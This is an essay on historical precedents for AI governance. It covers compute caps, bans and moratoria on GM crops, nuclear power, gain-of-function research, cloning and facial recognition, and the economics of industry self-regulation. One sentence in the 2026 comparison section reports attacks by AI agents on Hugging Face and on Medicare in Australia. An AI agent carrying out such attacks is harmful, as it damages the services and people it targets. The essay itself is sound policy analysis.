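Some numeric limits kept their meaning as technology improved. An embryo on day 14 is at the same stage whoever grows it, and a 150-kiloton nuclear test releases the same energy in any decade. Warships of a given tonnage did improve, but slowly. If a FLOP cap lasted as long as the Washington treaty, a little under 15 years, and algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, algorithms would be nearly five million times as efficient after the first 14 years.

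The embryo rule was easy to accept because for a generation scientists could not reach its limit, and the serious campaign to change it began once they reached it. Aguirre's proposed cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would likewise stop nobody on the day it took effect. But developers might reach it within a few years, and objections from rich companies would probably be harder to resist than those from embryologists.

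The computer limits of the 1990s are the closest match to an AI cap because they were based on computing speed. Officials kept raising them as ordinary shops began selling machines as fast as recent supercomputers. A limit on clusters of frontier chips should be easier to hold for a while, since so few factories make the chips. The 1990s limits also applied only to exports. Americans could own computers of any speed, so the limits never forced American research to stop, as a domestic cap would for research above it.

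Better algorithms are more like encryption code, which was exported in a printed book. Trained models are harder for a foreign rival to copy, because a small team can write an encryption program but can't afford to train a frontier model. That difference lasts only until somebody publishes the model's weights.

### Checking from outside

The computer formulas were meant to produce a single number that was easy to calculate, open to government audit and independent of software. Training compute meets most of these requirements, but it describes a training run rather than a machine, so an inspector can't determine it by examining the hardware. The computer rules also counted machines on an ordinary network separately, and an AI cap that did the same would give developers a reason to split training across such machines.

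Outsiders can try to estimate training compute from electricity use, as seismologists estimated the yield of nuclear tests from ground shaking. At the rates used for the 25-megawatt sites, $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 10 gigawatt-hours. Newer chips need less, though, and data centres also use power to serve customers. Electricity use therefore may not show whether a training run took place, whereas seismologists knew that an explosion had. Seismologists also needed access to each other's test sites to agree on a formula, and rival governments would probably have to accept something similar for data centres.

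Parameter counts, by contrast, leave almost no trace outside the building, but anyone who obtains the weights can count the parameters in minutes. As with *Gorizia* in dry dock, a foreign government might learn the true count only through an accident, such as a leak. The leaked file wouldn't reveal the training compute, so an inspector would need the developer's records to check it.

### Who wanted the numbers changed

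Industries subject to these limits usually worked to loosen them, and some helped design the measure. A committee of industry and government members devised the 2006 computer formula. That is a precedent for OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a yardstick, and for the suspicion that companies prefer measures they can tolerate. On encryption, privacy groups lobbied alongside the software industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Five House committees took up their bill. The Clinton administration opposed it, then relaxed the rules itself in 1999. An AI cap that required close monitoring of private computing could unite the two groups again.

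A law can temporarily stop the executive branch from changing a numeric limit. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer limits, but he kept them because the 1998 act required it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the act. The threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill would have less of this protection because it would be updated annually.

People who demand a limit may not take part when officials reconsider it. Shurcliff's campaign helped to end the American supersonic airliner program, but before drafting its 2026 proposal the FAA held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. Polls now show wide support for slowing AI, but if that support faded, AI companies would still be lobbying.

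The warship limit was different because the governments it bound had asked for it. Each wanted to spend less and trusted the others to do the same, and the arrangement lasted until Japan decided it could gain more by building. Altman and Amodei, who compete with each other, have asked for common limits for similar reasons. The 1936 treaty's limit on gun size relaxed automatically if a named country refused to join, and a similar clause could answer the objection that a foreign rival would ignore a limit on AI. But such a clause also lets any named country undo the limit by refusing, as Japan did in 1936.

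## Bans and moratoria on other technologies

Governments have also stopped technologies outright, rather than limiting their size or speed, usually after an accident or a disclosure frightened the public or scientists. Some of these halts lasted decades, and others lapsed within three years. The longest halts came under two conditions that don't fit AI well. The people who imposed them gave up little, and companies already needed approval in advance, so officials could stop a technology by withholding approval.

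### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have altered in a laboratory, typically so that the plant kills insects or survives weedkiller. Under a 1990 European law, companies needed approval before they could sell or grow a new one. *Chronology*, a Canadian government timeline, records 18 approvals of GM products between 1994 and 1998, nine of them for crops. The European Union approved almost none for more than five years after October 1998.

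Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. No accident with a GM crop caused the rise. Charlie Harrison, who surveyed six historians for *Go Mobilize* (2023), points to events in 1996 and 1997 that included Britain's mad cow crisis, the arrival of the first GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. British officials had insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, and by 1996 the evidence suggested that some had. Shoppers lost faith in food regulators in general just as GM food arrived.

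The protests were mostly small, such as an occupation of the American seed company Monsanto's offices by activists dressed as superheroes, but the press covered them heavily. Campaigners also had allies in power, including Green parties in several national governments. From 1997 some countries banned crops that the EU had already approved. According to the European Environment Agency's *Genetically modified organisms*, Greece and France used a safeguard clause against GM oilseed rape in late 1998. By the spring of 1999, campaigns against supermarkets had persuaded the big chains to drop GM ingredients. Monsanto's 5 million dollar European advertising campaign in 1998 failed to win the argument.

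In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the food chain. edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations* reports that other governments promised not to approve any product until someone had shown that it did no harm. A minority could block approvals because each one needed a weighted majority of member states. Nobody formally declared a moratorium. A diplomat told The Independent that member states could hardly announce that they would not apply the law.

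The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) reports that American maize exports to the EU averaged about 300 million dollars a year before the halt, then fell to less than a tenth of that. The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but in 2006 the WTO's judges found that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003. They also found that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of 27 applications, and that six countries' own bans broke trade rules because they lacked a proper scientific basis. The judges did not require the EU to change its system. Canada and Argentina settled for twice-yearly talks, and the United States held off retaliating.

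By the time of the ruling, the EU had its labelling rules and had resumed approvals, starting in May 2004 with a maize for human consumption. But the starch potato it approved in 2010 was only the second GM crop it had cleared for cultivation in 12 years, and a European court annulled that approval in 2013. When a 2015 law allowed countries to opt out of growing MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from 1998, nineteen did so for all or part of their territory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Monsanto did not object to any of the opt-outs. MON 810 is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU, and Spain has about 95% of the area planted with it, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025).

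The moratorium ended when the EU met its stated condition, but a near-ban on cultivation has lasted 28 years. European shoppers saw little benefit from GM food, farmers could use ordinary seed, and most of the companies that lost sales were foreign. Europe also kept importing GM crops for animal feed. The European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) announced four more approvals, for import but not for cultivation.

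In June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser rules for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. According to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026), regulators will judge a plant by its final genetic characteristics instead of by how breeders made it. Plants with small changes that ordinary breeding could also produce will face roughly the same rules as conventional crops. Europe needed more than two decades and a new generation of techniques to make this change. An AI law would make a similar change if it replaced a compute threshold with a test of the finished model.

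### Nuclear power

American states began restricting new nuclear reactors before any major accident, starting with Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, says the main reason was the lack of permanent storage for nuclear waste. It says safety, cost overruns and public opposition also mattered, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It counts fourteen states with some form of restriction. A few banned new plants or required a vote of the legislature or the public. Others, including California, made new plants wait until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of the waste.

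The federal government still has no such repository, so a condition that sounded temporary has blocked new reactors in California for fifty years. The Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI also has a condition instead of an end date, so it too could last longer than its sponsors intend.

Only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, so the reactor owners argued that California's law was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds, saying that plants might become expensive to run without somewhere to put the waste. If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety in the same way, states might still be able to restrict data centres over power bills and water, but might lose the power to restrict models on safety grounds.

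Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its restrictions on nuclear power, in 2016, followed by Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia. Illinois lifted the rest of its ban in January 2026, and New Jersey then became the sixth state in a decade to repeal fully, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. Rising demand for electricity, some of it from data centres, was one reason for the repeals. Twelve states still had restrictions in December 2025, according to the federal programme GAIN's *State Activites in Nuclear Overview* (2025). A New York state senator, however, planned a bill for a new two-year moratorium, Bloomberg Government reported in *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

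Germany's nuclear phase-out took a generation of organised opposition. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, the Green party grew partly out of that movement, and in 2002 a government that included the Greens passed a law to close all reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' operating lives in late 2010. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered the shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors, and that summer parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia had cut gas supplies. The state agreed to pay the power companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation.

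Fukushima mattered in Germany because an organized anti-nuclear movement, a recent law and a party in parliament were already in place, even though the accident revealed little about German reactors. France had the same news and many more reactors, but kept them. Elsewhere, governments have started to reverse older decisions against nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* links to a survey of nuclear bans weakening around the world.

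### Dangerous virus experiments

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air between mammals. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains to watch, but critics fear that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused this work for about a year, as geneticists had paused some experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference.

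The US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on certain viruses only after a run of laboratory mistakes in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it admitted sending out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these mistakes involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it much harder to promise that a dangerous virus would not escape from a laboratory. Scientists who wanted a halt formed the Cambridge Working Group in July, and in October the White House suspended new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

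The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of proposals by an expert panel, which examined only a few. The Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan brought the issue back. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with poor oversight, and suspended funding for it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. They missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing it.

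The US government could stop much of this research in a day because it was paying for it. Neither pause made the experiments illegal, and a privately funded laboratory could have continued them. AI companies pay for their own training, so cutting grants would barely slow them.

### Cloning people

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to refrain as well. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning in January 1998, and California and other states passed their own bans. Britain passed a ban in under three weeks in 2001, after a court ruled that the existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos.

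The bans on cloning people have held well, and no one has shown a credible case of a cloned baby. Countries gave up very little by adopting them. Infertile couples have other treatments, and the procedure is dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Almost no industry stood to make money from cloning people, and countries that banned it did not fall behind in anything.

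Even so, Congress never passed a federal ban. Nearly everyone in the debate opposed cloning babies, and the House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003. But the bill also outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, and the Senate could not agree on that part. AI has a similar split between those who want to ban superintelligence and company heads such as Amodei, who want to slow development but oppose stopping it. Each group could block the other's bill.

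### Police use of facial recognition

San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, largely because of tests by researchers and campaigners. Researchers at MIT had found that commercial programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's program to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches. More than a dozen cities passed similar bans, many of them after the murder of George Floyd and the news that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a false match. Amazon suspended sales of its program to the police in 2020.

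San Francisco's facial recognition ban turned out to forbid city-issued iPhones that unlock by recognising the user's face, and the supervisors had to amend it within months. A legal definition of dangerous AI could easily cover harmless products in the same way.

Some bans on police use of facial recognition were relaxed when crime rose. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 for investigating violent crimes. Virginia almost entirely forbade local police to use it in 2021, then loosened its law a year later. Other bans have survived partly because the police could get around them. Journalists found that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

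### Why some halts lasted

| Halt | What people used instead | Who bore most of the cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in the EU | Ordinary seed, imported GM feed | Foreign seed companies and exporters | Approvals resumed in 2004, little cultivation |
| New reactors in US states | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Electricity customers, people living near coal plants | Six full repeals since 2016 |
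| Nuclear power in Germany | Coal, renewables, imported power | Power companies, taxpayers, electricity customers | Complete since 2023 |
| Gain-of-function research in the US | Other virus research | A small number of laboratories | Lapsed in 2017, new pause in 2025 |
| Cloning people | Fertility treatment | Almost nobody | In force |
| Police facial recognition in US cities | Ordinary detective work, other agencies' searches | Police, some crime victims | Several cities and states relaxed their rules |

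Germany's nuclear phase-out doesn't fit a simple rule that costly bans get abandoned, because Germans paid a good deal for it and completed it anyway. The country's anti-nuclear movement was unusually strong, and the cost of closing a reactor reaches people slowly, through electricity bills that also reflect everything else that affects power prices.

Much of the difference between these cases comes from who had to approve a change. European ministers stopped GM crops by withholding votes, and California's reactor law stays in force until somebody repeals it or builds a waste repository. In both places, the side that wanted change had to win a political fight. The White House imposed the gain-of-function pause on its own, and officials could end it without outside approval.

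### Studies of restraint as a set

Several researchers have tried to collect cases systematically, since anyone can pick one that suits their argument about AI. Matthijs Maas, who works on AI law and policy, has the longest list. His "Paths Untaken" project had about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he said many still needed much more investigation. In a 2022 essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, he argued that people are too pessimistic about restraint. His examples include Japan's long restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, Edward Teller's unbuilt 10-gigaton bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered.

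The list is broad by design, which weakens it as evidence. It mixes deliberate bans with funding cuts, bureaucratic quarrels and inventions that nobody had thought of. Some entries probably don't show restraint. For example, Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol ones partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the 1900s were also poor. He concedes that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in past cases, such as a long period of development with no profitable uses.

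The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter rule in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then pick promising ones to study. They have investigated three of the fourteen cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They have not investigated GM crops, which are also on the list.

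AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three studies by Jeffrey Heninger. People gave up large sums, which he estimates at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year for geoengineering. Social norms can stop people from pursuing even technologies that valuable, especially when enforceable rules support the norms, and opponents cite accidents such as Fukushima for decades. Regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong and little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse. Limits on use also slow development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, after which companies built fewer and learned less.

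AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its three cases is that it isn't clear anyone could have captured the value. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, and no vaccine maker could have collected the value of the lives that a faster trial would have saved. If so, the cases may not meet the project's own definition, because nobody gave up a large profit. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for their product directly. Heninger argued in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that existing institutions have already achieved long pauses. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, so its benefits are far easier to realise than a reactor's and politicians will be slower to block it.

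Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. He describes these figures as judgements made after a few hours of reading per case. He had taken part in AI protests, and he chose only cases that had a protest movement. His estimates are useful as a rough ranking, but not as measurements in a forecast.

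Harrison was answering Mustafa Suleyman, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that technologies as widely useful as AI always spread. One of Suleyman's examples is the Ottoman Empire, which eventually adopted the printing press in 1727. Harrison replies that even a temporary delay can matter, and that most of the earlier technologies were developed by lone inventors and small workshops, while frontier AI is built by a handful of very large companies. A few large companies are easier to regulate than many small developers, but they are also better at lobbying.

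#### The cases nobody remembers

All these collections start from halts that happened, so they can't show how often public alarm leads to one. That would require a list of every technology that alarmed people, including those where legislators did nothing. Nobody has such a list, because bills that die in committee leave few records.

In 1976, California's legislature passed a nuclear moratorium that is famous among energy lawyers. Soon afterwards, the state's voters rejected a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power much more tightly. Voters in six other states also rejected such measures that year. A history that recorded only the moratoria would make the public of 1976 look far more hostile to reactors than it was. Voters were considerably more willing to restrict data centres in November 2026, when they backed nearly every local limit.

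Maas stresses the opposite bias, that people underestimate how often restraint happens because historians write about the weapons that states built, while a quietly cancelled project may survive only as a footnote. Both biases are real, and without a proper sample nobody can tell which is larger. The collections can show that a halt is possible against strong interests and what tended to accompany one, but not how often halts happen.

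### How AI compares in 2026

Several conditions that preceded earlier halts are now present. There have been frightening disclosures of attacks by AI agents on Hugging Face and on Medicare in Australia, though these were closer to the laboratory mistakes of 2014 than to Fukushima. Most Americans want slower development. In 2023 Harrison identified the lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protesters, but members of Congress have since introduced a ban, and some of the most eminent researchers in the field support one. AI companies have asked for a slower pace, which Monsanto never did for GM crops. Frontier training, unlike fertility medicine or police cameras, also needs large numbers of chips from a small number of factories.

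*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of lessons scholars have drawn from atomic history, adds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most then fail. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Scholars cited in the review attribute the rejection partly to the advantage the plan would have locked in for the Americans. The Chinese government would see much the same problem in a treaty that froze AI while American companies were ahead.

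The AI industry has more political influence than the industry in any of these cases. American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Elon Musk alone spent over three times as much on the 2026 midterms, though not all of it had to do with AI. Harrison's 2023 judgment that AI companies were not yet spending more than the biotechnology companies had is out of date.

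AI is a mixed case on substitutes. Most proposals would leave current models on sale, so people would keep their chatbots and lose only better future ones. Voters rarely miss a product they have never used, which helped Europe do without GM food. But businesses that expect next year's model to do more of their work know what they would lose, as do hospitals and drug companies that hope for new treatments.

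A country would find it harder to give up large AI models on its own than GM crops or nuclear reactors. Europeans who worried about GM food could avoid eating it even if American farmers grew it, and Germany could import electricity after closing its reactors. A country that stopped training large models would still face cyberattacks from foreign models, and would have weaker ones to defend itself with. Risky virus research poses the same problem because a leak anywhere can start a pandemic. The United States stopped funding such research in 2014 and 2025, but foreign laboratories could still use other money.

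AI also lacks the approval system that let small groups of officials stop GM crops. Companies in Europe needed approval before they could sell the crops, and five governments could block it. An American developer may release a model unless someone finds a legal power to stop it, so deadlock in Congress favors developers. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would reverse this, because officials who feared blame could hold a model back by not signing, and companies, not their opponents, would need a majority in Congress.

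## Whether self-regulation forestalls law

Flu researchers paused their riskiest experiments in 2012, but the US government still suspended funding for that kind of work two years later. Geneticists had paused some of their experiments in 1974, and Congress never passed a law to regulate them. Industries and professions that restrain themselves usually hope to avoid new laws, as AI companies may with their pledges. Economists have worked out when that hope is reasonable, and a few researchers have tested it, mostly by studying polluters.

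### How much voluntary action is enough

People who want a law have to find one another, raise money, hire lobbyists and hold legislators' attention for months or years. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that people will do this only if the law is worth more to them than the effort it takes. Companies can anticipate this and improve their conduct first, just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

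Suppose a law would bring the public 10 units of benefit and organising a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily deliver $v$ units of the same benefit, the law would add only $10 - v$, and a campaign is worthwhile only if

$$10 - v > 4.$$

Voluntary action worth 6 is therefore enough to stop the campaign. If a scandal makes people so angry that organising costs only 2, companies must offer action worth 8. If organising costs 12, nobody campaigns and companies don't need to do anything, however much harm they cause.

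Economists already had a theory of how an established company keeps a rival out of its market, for example by building spare capacity so that it can threaten a price war. Companies in this model instead deter campaigners by making them better off, so they have less to campaign for.

The public isn't necessarily worse off when self-regulation forestalls a law. Suppose a successful campaign for the law would bring the public 10 units of benefit at a cost of 4, a net gain of 6. If the companies voluntarily provide 6 units, the public does just as well without campaigning. If complying with the law would cost the companies 7 and the voluntary step costs them 3, they save 4.

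The public does lose if it overestimates what a voluntary step is worth. A step that seems worth 6 but delivers only 2 still prevents the campaign, leaving the public with 2. People who bear the harm but cannot organise, such as foreigners or future generations, can also lose, because companies only need to satisfy potential campaigners.

Campaigns often fail, so companies can head them off with smaller steps. If the campaign in the example has only an even chance of success, its expected gain is half of $10 - v$, and a step worth 2 is enough to stop it. Companies that wait may have to offer more, because a movement that already has members, staff and lawyers has met most of its organising costs. If carrying on would cost the movement only 1 more unit and success were certain, companies would have to offer 9.

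### Agreements made under threat of a law

Companies in that model act alone, and the government promises nothing in return. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, instead study a deal in which a regulator offers not to seek a law if a polluter agrees to cut its pollution by a certain amount. The polluter compares the cost of that cut with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the legislature would pass it.

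Suppose the law would require a cut of 10 tons. Each ton is harder to remove than the last, so assume the cost equals the square of the cut, or 100 units for 10 tons.

| Chance that the law passes | Most the company would pay to avoid it | Largest cut it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4.5 tons |
| 40% | 40 | 6.3 tons |
| 80% | 80 | 8.9 tons |

Even a weak threat of a law gets a company to cut a fair amount of pollution, because the first tons cost the least to cut. The regulator also has a minimum cut it will accept, and the two sides bargain over the range between that and the most the company will offer. Segerson and Miceli find that with a single company, some deal always suits both sides, and the cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the threat is strong enough, the cut may even reach the level that is best for society. With several companies, each can hope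 that the others will do enough to prevent the law, and this free-riding makes a deal less likely.

A company acting alone wants the threat of a law to disappear, while a regulator negotiating a deal needs that threat to stay credible. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) combines these situations in a model where the company can reduce its pollution a little before negotiations begin. The regulator then decides how much effort to put into getting a bill through the legislature, and puts in less when there is less left to gain.

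For example, let the ideal law be worth 100 units to society, and let the regulator push hard enough to give it a 50% chance, at a cost of 25 units of effort. Society can expect $0.5 \times 100 - 25 = 25$. Now suppose the company first makes voluntary cuts worth 60. Only 40 units remain to be won, and if the cost of effort rises with the square of the bill's chances, the regulator settles for a 20% chance at a cost of 4. The law is much less likely, but society can expect

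$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 60 - 4 = 64.$$

Early self-regulation has forestalled the law to a large extent, and the public is better off.

This changes if the regulator was going to negotiate. The company's final bill then depends on the pollution cut it agrees to, so it will clean up early only if doing so weakens the regulator's bargaining position and leads to a smaller cut. When that happens, the public is worse off than if the company had waited. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that voluntary steps by companies and negotiated agreements work badly together.

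Economists don't agree on this. In an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, two of the three economists behind the campaign model, the regulator tries for a law first and offers a subsidised agreement only if the law fails. That model gives the opposite result. The answer depends on the order of moves and on whether the regulator pays a subsidy, both of which vary between countries. American agencies have often invited companies to join programmes with goals set in advance, while European and Japanese agencies have tended to bargain with them.

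*Private Politics and Public Regulation* also models boycotts and the passage of time. In that model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the cost of administering rules but causes delay. Activists gain from it when no regulator is active, because companies self-regulate to prevent or end a boycott. When a regulator is active, companies gain instead, and they self-regulate to keep public rules away.

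### Emissions data and survey experiments

The theory makes two predictions that researchers can test separately. A stronger threat of law should make companies do more voluntarily, and voluntary action should reduce public support for a law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the first claim with data on the toxic chemical releases that American factories have had to report to the federal government since 1987. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily people could organise, and found that companies cut their releases more where this measure suggested a greater threat of regulation.

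Membership is an indirect measure, though. Places with many conservationists may also have greener customers and employees, who can influence a company even when no law is in prospect. Companies may also cut pollution to save money, since it can be a symptom of wasteful production, as Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The membership study also doesn't measure whether the cuts prevented any law, which is the question that matters most to a company.

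Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the second claim in survey experiments about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

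The result for activists is the most important, since they would have to spend the time and money to organise. The effect of full participation also fits the theory, because if a few companies stay out, a law could still reduce the harm they cause.

These experiments measure what people want shortly after they read about a programme. In a real dispute, opponents would tell the same people that the programme was weak. The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues also showed that people's stated wishes are a poor guide to their actions. Two other studies found that when companies announce a change in their own practices, public support for a law requiring the change can instead rise, apparently because the announcement alerts people to a problem. The effect depended on people's political views. A company that admits a danger to look responsible therefore risks increasing support for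 regulation.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Voluntary action that reduces support for a law is good for the public only if the action is real. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tests this for Responsible Care, a program that the main American chemical trade association adopted in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. Each company therefore wants the others to behave but is tempted to leave the work to them.

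Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required measures such as waste-reduction programmes but set no targets for the reduction, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves once a year and submitted the result, signed by the chief executive. The association had expelled no member for poor performance when King and Lenox wrote, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

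King and Lenox used the same federal reports on toxic releases, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

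Big, well-known companies were more likely to be members, as the theory predicts, because they have the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to be members, perhaps because membership shielded them from criticism. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. But members reduced theirs more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants, and after 1990 they improved no faster than before the programme existed.

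King and Lenox are cautious about the negative effect. It disappeared when they compared each company with itself before and after joining, a stricter test but one with limited data, since most members were in the programme from the beginning. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The safest reading is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress. A later study with more years of data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After correcting for the kind of company that chose to join, it found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

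*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion paper, found the opposite pattern for accidents. Members had about 69% fewer, or roughly three fewer a year for every 100 plants. Companies probably put more effort into the parts of the code that protected them, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people.

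The programme didn't stop Congress from legislating either. In November 1990, thirteen months after the association adopted Responsible Care, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require emission controls for 189 toxic pollutants and to make companies plan for chemical accidents. Those amendments had been in preparation for years, so Responsible Care may have come too late to affect them. The programme later became stricter, requiring every member from 2005 to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

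King and Lenox could check the industry's promises only because a law forced companies to publish their emissions. They say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that increased with the risk.

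The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few experiments. They also banned growing more than 10 litres of a culture carrying spliced DNA known to make a harmful product, because a larger volume is more likely to leak. The NIH could take grants away from scientists who broke the rules but had no power over private companies, most of which said they would follow the guidelines anyway. When drug companies wanted to brew insulin in large tanks, officials granted exceptions to the 10-litre rule and then relaxed it.

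The guidelines did not calm everyone. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months, and early in 1977 it passed its own ordinance. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year. The leading Senate bill, from Edward Kennedy, would have set up a national commission to regulate the research, including in private laboratories. Kennedy withdrew his support by the autumn, and none of the bills became law.

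Scientists' restraint was only one of several possible reasons the bills failed. Hundreds of scientists lobbied against them, fearing they would put detailed research rules into law. New evidence that summer suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become dangerous to people, and Kennedy cited new evidence when he changed his position. Nobody had fallen ill. Self-regulation may also have created the demand for a law, since the public heard about the danger from the scientists' own letter. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted doing so.

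The scientists did have workable rules in place before Congress began to write its own. Legislators could drop the bills without leaving the research unregulated, and the NIH could loosen the guidelines as the evidence improved without asking Congress, which would have taken longer to change a statute.

### Video game ratings

The threat was much more explicit for video games. In 1993 *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear out an opponent's spine, reached home consoles. That December Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games, and in early 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on ratings. Under the bill, the industry would have about a year to produce a credible rating system of its own, after which the commission could impose one.

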